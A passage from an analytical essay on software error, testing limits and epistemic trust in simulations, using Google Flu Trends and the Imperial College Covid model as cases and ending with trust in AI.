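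Most Big Data programs don't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft. Still, a low failure rate can mean many failures if a program runs often. If border software scored a million travellers a day and failed on 0.1% of them, it would get 1,000 scores wrong every day.

### The reply on "soak testing"

In their 2019 paper, Symons and Horner respond to this approach, which they call "soak testing" and describe as running a program for some period, recording its errors and analysing them statistically. They say there is "much to be said" for it, but give two reasons why it doesn't solve their problem. It exercises only a tiny share of the program's paths, and its statistics describe observed behaviour, not the software itself. They argue that nobody can infer the code's error distribution from that behaviour, because nobody can fully work out how the behaviour relates to the code.

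The first reason doesn't matter for estimating a failure rate, because the calculation works however few paths the runs cover. The second is correct, but it concerns faults rather than failures. Testers call something wrong in the software a fault and a wrong output a failure. In a footnote to *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner say that their argument concerns faults, but Symons and Alvarado use it in a paper that defines errors as the ways in which software may fail. Sampling can estimate how often the program fails, even though it can't reveal how faults are spread through the code.

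Bertolino and Strigini describe a similar split among people who assess critical software. Those at the "statistical" extreme want claims about reliability to rest on realistic testing or use, while those at the "perfectionist" extreme want convincing signs that the software has no defects. Symons and Horner write as if only signs of defect-free software counted, although someone deciding whether to rely on a program often needs only the evidence from realistic testing or use.

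Part of their argument still holds, because a failure rate doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose two border programs each fail on 0.01% of travellers, but one fails on people at random and the other fails every time on people from one small island. Each would have about a 74% chance of passing the test of 3,000 runs, but the second is much more unfair, and its failure rate would jump if an airline opened a route to the island. Someone has to look specifically for this kind of error to find it, and there may be too many possible groups to check all of them.

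### How many errors do programs contain?

Researchers have also counted errors directly. For *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, Horner and Symons (2019) looked at every abstract that mentioned software error in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a leading journal. They kept the eleven studies that covered at least five projects, a broad range of error types and a variety of applications. Horner added an analysis of the Linux operating system, excluding its kernel.

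The rates ranged from 0.5 errors per hundred lines for operating system kernels to 3 per hundred for sources that included a military sonar project. Horner and Symons conclude that the average has stayed at about one or two per hundred lines for nearly 40 years, whatever the software is for.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. One of the eleven sources gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and several others report only summaries. Horner and Symons say in one place that the errors were found after the software went into operation, and in another that the rates date from the end of system testing, which should give a different number. The Linux figure comes from a static analyser, so it may include false alarms and may not belong in the same table as errors found by other means.

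The software researcher Les Hatton tried to measure the effects of errors as well as their number. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) describes his experiment T1, which applied static analysis to several million lines of scientific software in C and Fortran. *The quality and reliability of scientific software* (Hatton, 1993) reports an average of one detectable fault per 80 lines of C and one per 130 lines of Fortran, or about 1.3 and 0.8 per hundred lines. These rates are close to Horner and Symons's average.

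Experiment T2 compared the outputs of different programs. *How accurate is scientific software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) describes about 15 large commercial packages for processing seismic data, which separate teams had written to implement the same kinds of algorithm. The 1993 paper compares nine packages on the same data with the same settings. *The T Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports that the packages agreed to six significant figures at first, but to only one by the end of the computation. Hatton considers other explanations and attributes the disagreement to software failure.

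Symons and Horner misdescribe this result in their 2014 paper. They say that about 15 "randomly chosen" systems from diverse scientific fields produced results with at most one significant digit. Hatton surveyed faults in software from many industries, but he compared outputs only in seismic processing. That comparison also measured how closely the packages agreed, not how accurate they were. If nine packages give nine different answers, at least eight are wrong, but the remaining one could be right to six figures.

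T2 supports part of the 2016 argument. Hatton and Roberts found that the disagreement was "nonrandom" and grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. This suggests that averaging the outputs of several packages might not remove software errors the way averaging thermometer readings removes scatter. But Hatton and Roberts could measure the disagreement even though nobody had tested all the paths.

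Other scientific software seems to do better. Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook found low defect densities in climate models by counting defects that developers had reported or fixed. This count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and a small numerical error is easy to miss unless someone compares independent programs, so the finding doesn't contradict Hatton.

A stable average error rate is slightly at odds with Horner and Symons's other claim, that nobody can characterise the errors in large programs. In 2014, they said that statistics can "at least partially" characterise the distribution of errors in science without software. If the average is sound, it does the same for software, because it implies that a program of 100,000 lines will have roughly 1,000 to 2,000 errors.

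They could reply that an average over many projects is a poor guide to any one of them. In the banking study they cite, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average. The number of errors is also a poor guide to how often a program fails. Strigini and Littlewood report that in one AT&T telephone system, 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. They even doubt that a program contains a definite number of faults, since one programmer may fix with a single change what another fixes with three. *Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* also says that measuring the effects of defects is much harder than measuring their density. So a company could use the average to guess how much debugging a new program will need, but it would still have to sample the program's output to find out how often that output is wrong.

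## How far should results from such software be trusted?

Symons and Alvarado's main example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. It is a good test of their argument because it failed publicly and several groups of researchers tried to find out why.

### What Google Flu Trends did

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but one or two weeks late. Google wanted to estimate this share sooner. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google's engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2007 and used an automated process to pick the 45 that best matched the CDC's figures. A simple formula then estimated the share of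 doctor visits for flu-like illness from the popularity of those 45 searches.

When a new strain of flu spread through the United States in spring 2009, the service's estimates of the outbreak's intensity were 30 to 40 times too low, Olson and colleagues found. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff at Google and the CDC, found that almost half of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling). People searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. In September 2009 Google switched to a new model with about 160 searches, mostly about symptoms.

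The new model later overestimated flu instead. For one week in January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to Google's own paper, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013). Olson and colleagues calculated that its estimate of the epidemic's intensity over the whole 2012–13 season was 2.68 times the official one.

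Symons and Alvarado also write that the service overestimated flu by a large margin 100 times out of 108 during the 2011–12 flu season. The 108 are weeks, so they cover more than two years and can't all fall in one season. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives the period as 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, and reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of those weeks, but not that they were always far too high. The failure therefore lasted much longer than Symons and Alvarado suggest. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

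### Why did it fail?

Researchers have offered at least five explanations:

- **Season.** The 2009 pandemic began in spring. Cook and colleagues suggest that people with flu may search for different things in summer than in winter.
- **Age and place.** Olson and colleagues point out that the pandemic mostly affected younger people and hit some regions much harder than others, unlike the outbreaks that Google used to build the model.
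- **Neglected statistics.** Lazer and colleagues criticise Google for leaving the CDC's recent reports out of the model, although these were a good guide to the following weeks.
- **Changes to the search engine.** Lazer and colleagues also suspect Google's updates to its search engine. If the engine shows people more flu-related results, they may make more flu-related searches without being ill.
- **News coverage.** Copeland and colleagues blame heavy reporting on flu in 2012–13. Google had a program to remove sudden jumps in searches, but it was looking for jumps of a few days, not a whole season. Lazer and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the estimates were already about 65% too high at the start of 2012, before the heavy coverage.

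Symons and Alvarado focus on the fact that nobody could say for certain where the errors came from, and they don't choose between the explanations they discuss. They argue that designers constantly change all software, not just Google's search engine, and that people can't test the results for error. They conclude that the software behind Google Flu Trends "falls prey to the path complexity catastrophe", their name for the explosive growth in the number of paths.

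The example doesn't support this conclusion. In all five explanations, either the relationship between searches and flu changed or the engineers modelled it badly. These problems count as errors in the paper's broad sense, but none is a coding error, and neither testing every path nor proving the program correct would have revealed them.

Nobody ruled out a coding error either, since outsiders couldn't see the code. But the disagreement about causes has a simpler explanation than the number of paths. Google kept the search terms secret, and Olson and colleagues say that this made it hard to identify what went wrong. (Google had a reason for secrecy. When a newspaper published one of the terms in 2008, searches for it went up immediately.)

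Researchers easily detected the failure by comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures, without inspecting any code. Lazer and colleagues also caught a mistake in Google's files by comparing figures. One file was supposed to contain the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years, but it didn't match Google's main page. Using an archived copy of the website, they worked out that the file contained the 2008 model's results. They found a similar mismatch in the 2013 model's data but couldn't explain it.

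The case also counts against the claim that statistics can deal with software errors only if the errors are random. Google Flu Trends' errors were not random, since an overestimate one week tended to be followed by another the next. This pattern made the errors easier to correct. Lazer and colleagues built a model that combined Google's estimates with the CDC's older reports, the time of year and Google's recent errors. In 2013–14 its average error was 0.085 percentage points, against 0.211 for Google's estimates alone. Thirty weeks of national data were too few for this difference to be statistically significant, but the improvement across ten regions was significant.

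How accurate the estimates seem depends on how people compare them with the official figures. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, largely because the estimates rose and fell with the official figures. Olson and colleagues reply that estimates can do this and still be far too high or too low. In 2012–13 the estimates rose and fell very closely with the official figures (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the estimated intensity was more than double the official one.

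### Can an opaque computation earn trust?

Philosophers disagree about what would justify trust in a computation that nobody can follow. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's examples is an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, its next cup will probably be good, and people can know this without understanding how it works.

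Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. Someone who believes a simulation's result has a justified belief if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world.
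2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would infect.
3. **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that worked in earlier simulations lend support to new ones that use them properly.
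4. **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge by itself a rather weak basis for trusting results, and verification and validation a stronger one. They also cite Symons and Horner as allies who think people can trust software even though nobody can test all its paths.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, take a stricter view. They say that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and that without these a simulation is little more than speculation. They oppose extending "epistemic entitlement" to simulations. This is the entitlement we have in everyday life to trust our eyes, our memory and what other people tell us without checking them first. Some philosophers,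 drawing on Tyler Burge, argue that scientists can trust simulations in a similar way.

Symons and Alvarado reply that science has stricter norms than everyday life. They argue that people should hold a simulation to the standards they apply to scientific instruments, rather than treat it as an expert witness, even if experts built it. In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2022) goes further and argues that simulations are instruments, rather than a kind of mathematics or experiment.

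It seems right not to give a new simulation the default trust we give a friend who says it's raining. The friend has usually looked outside, and we have a lifetime of experience with friends but no such record for the simulation.

But the argument against default trust isn't much of an objection to Durán and Formanek, who don't ask for such trust. They rely on validation, which is empirical evidence, and their account of verification includes good software engineering. The two sides mostly agree about what scientists should check.

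Symons and Alvarado disagree more with Durán and Formanek about simulations that nobody has checked. If a new simulation is very reliable but nobody has evidence of this, a scientist who believes its results has a justified belief under Durán and Formanek's basic definition, but is speculating according to Symons and Alvarado. Durán and Formanek narrow the gap by adding that a researcher who considers a checking method reliable must give reasons, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

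A more practical difference arises when there is little to check results against. Durán and Formanek say that climate science relies heavily on expert knowledge because data for validation are scarce. They consider expert knowledge a weaker basis for trust than validation, so scientists have to rely on it most when validation is hardest. Symons and Alvarado's caution is most useful in such cases.

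Google Flu Trends also shows that a good track record may not last. Over the years Google used to build the original model, the model's estimates for New York matched local figures with a score of 0.89 out of 1, but Olson and colleagues found a score of 0.03 for the period after that. This is compatible with reliabilism, which holds only that a reliable process will probably stay reliable in similar situations. But it's hard to know beforehand which differences between situations matter, and few people would have guessed that a flu model would depend so much on searches for bronchitis.

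### Is a limit on testing the same as opacity?

Whether software is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, depends on what it means for complete knowledge of a process to be "impossible" for people. Durán and Formanek point out that it is logically possible for a person to check every step of a huge computation. They suggest a common-sense reading, on which something is impossible if humans can't do it with finite time, space and mental abilities. On this reading, testing 2^100 paths is impossible.

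Having 2^100 paths doesn't make a program opaque, because Humphreys's definition is about a process, and a single run of a program follows only one path. Nobody could test every path of the earlier program that adds 1 or 2 to a total at each of 100 conditionals, but anyone could follow one run with a pencil in a few minutes. Conversely, a program that does a trillion multiplications in a fixed order has only one path, but no person could follow it. So the limit on testing and opacity are separate problems, although large programs often have both.

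Some opacity may also be avoidable. Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman, who argues that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering and that well-designed software, built from clear modules, isn't opaque. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides details from programmers who don't need them. It does hide details, but a programmer can usually look them up, so they seem a poor example of something that people can't know.

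### Engineering standards for epidemic models

Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, address what developers should do about the limits of testing. They argue that when an epidemic model guides government policy, its developers should follow standards like those for aircraft and car control systems, because errors in the model could lead to many deaths.

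Their case study is the Covid-19 simulator from Imperial College London. In March 2020 it predicted about half a million deaths in the UK and 2 million in the US if governments did nothing, and it strongly influenced policy in both countries. Horner and Symons compared the public version with an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which divides software development into six phases:

| Phase | What Horner and Symons found in public |
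|---|---|
| Specification | No document |
| Logical design | No document |
| Physical design | No document, but some notes in the code |
| Implementation | About 10,000 executable statements, half of them in one file |
| Testing | Some test files, but no test plan or report |
| Maintenance | No manual |

The code seems to have grown out of a program that one person wrote in the early 2000s. A user has to enter 40 to 50 values to run it, and Horner and Symons suspect that only the people who wrote it can use it reliably.

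Horner and Symons want funders and scientific journals to require developers to publish the exact version of the code behind their results, along with its documentation. This is sensible, since Horner and Symons couldn't tell which version had produced the Imperial team's published reports. Another researcher ran the public code and reproduced some of the tables in the most influential report, but as Horner and Symons note, this doesn't show that the code is correct.

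The study has limits, most of which Horner and Symons acknowledge. The Imperial team had no duty to publish its documents, so it may have kept some private. Horner and Symons didn't assess the model's assumptions about the disease or identify any coding error that changed its predictions. They also accept that their standards would cost more and wouldn't guarantee error-free software. Critics might add that strict standards could slow research in an emergency. Horner and Symons think this risk is overstated, but they don't estimate how long the extra work would take.

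Their proposal brings their position close to Durán and Formanek's. If good engineering practice can make software more trustworthy without testing every path, people can have useful evidence about a program even when they don't know its error distribution. Horner and Symons call good practice necessary but not sufficient for using a simulation in public policy.

A written specification could also help with problems like those of Google Flu Trends. Horner and Symons want the specification to state the model's assumptions. A line such as "we assume that people with flu will keep searching for the same things" would have given health officials something specific to question.

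### From simulations to AI

Alvarado has since applied these ideas to AI. *Should We Replace Radiologists with Deep Learning?* (2022) draws on the finding that trained pigeons can spot breast cancer in medical images. Few people would replace radiologists with pigeons, even accurate ones, and Alvarado argues that accuracy alone doesn't justify replacing radiologists with neural networks either.

*AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023) argues that AI is above all a technology for gaining knowledge, because people design it for inquiry, feed it data and use it for tasks such as prediction and analysis. In *What Kind of Trust Does AI Deserve, if Any?*, Alvarado concludes that AI could deserve only epistemic trust, meaning trust in it as a source of knowledge. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether a system's diagnoses are reliable, but not whether the system is loyal or kind.

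The argument about paths doesn't transfer easily to neural networks, because most of what a network does depends on numbers it learned in training, not on conditionals that a programmer wrote. Networks are opaque for a different reason. Alvarado and Humphreys wrote in 2017 that some of the patterns inside such systems don't correspond to familiar concepts, and they asked whether people might never be able to understand those patterns.

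*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) replies to Humphreys's worry that such software pushes humans out of the centre of science. Ratti argues that opacity is a problem for some goals but not others. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops needs to know how the parts of a model correspond to genes and cells, and a large network doesn't show this. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can compare the network's results with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people still choose the data and decide which mistakes matter most, such as whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm.

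This is much the same answer that worked for Google Flu Trends, and it has the same weakness. Ratti describes networks that learn "shortcuts", such as classifying a scan as cancer because of non-medical information in the image. If a hospital printed a small label on scans from its cancer ward, a network could learn to detect the label and get nearly every scan from that hospital right, then fail at a hospital that doesn't use labels. Outside checks would catch this only if they included scans from other hospitals, and Ratti accepts that such shortcuts are hard to anticipate.

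Ratti also thinks machine learning can change what scientists aim for. If networks are good at classifying tumours but bad at explaining them, biologists who rely on networks may start to put classification ahead of explanation.
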